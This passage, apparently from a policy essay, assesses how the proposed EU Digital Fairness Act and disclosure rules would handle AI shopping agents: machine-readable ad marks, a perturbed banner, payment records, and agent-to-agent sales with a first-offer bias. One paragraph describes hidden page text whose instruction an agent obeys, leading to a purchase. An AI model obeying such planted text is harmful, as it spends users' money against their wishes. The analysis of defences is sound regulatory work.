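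| **Platform duties** | Keep the mark attached | Help if the user shares the answer | Keep both marks attached | Apply if a marketplace hosts the page | Apply if a marketplace hosts the agents |

To cover the altered banner, a disclosure rule would only need to require ads to carry a mark that software can read. At present the perturbation breaks no advertising rule because people see the same ad as before. If a mark were required, software would not need to recognise the banner from its pixels, and a simple program could detect that the mark was missing. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists the Act's ban on circumvention, Article 29, among its outright prohibitions. The ban covers conduct that undermines compliance with the Act's new digital rules. It would not obviously cover the banner, since no rule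 in that part of the proposal requires ads to be detectable by software.

The rule would rely mainly on the records to catch an undisclosed paid sentence. A dishonest operator could omit the label, the mark and the public entry, but it would still have to invoice the advertiser. Investigators with the power to demand both companies' accounts could compare them, and employees would know what to report.

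A furniture shop running an honest ad with an AI-made picture would have to add a payment record to the picture, and people who saw the ad would gain almost nothing from it. This would be little work if the shop's advertising software added the record automatically, but the rule would be hard to justify if the shop had to do it by hand for thousands of pictures.

Even complete disclosure can fail when a page contains hidden text. The page might truthfully label its hidden description as advertising, and an agent might still obey an instruction in it. The user could find the instruction afterwards, but preventing the resulting purchase requires an agent that resists such instructions or a law that prohibits them. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the Digital Fairness Act would give people who use AI agents a high level of protection.

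The case of the two agents is the hardest. Article 27 of the proposal would relax some duties to provide information when both sides of a sale are automated, which makes sense for notices designed for a human at a screen. The buyer would still need to know about payments that influenced the choice, and the requirements would provide that information. They would not help with the bias that Microsoft's researchers found in their simulated market, where agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received. A hotel could win a booking by answering a second sooner, without paying anyone or hiding anything. Preventing that would take a rule about how agents choose, such as a duty to wait a fixed time and compare all the offers that arrive.
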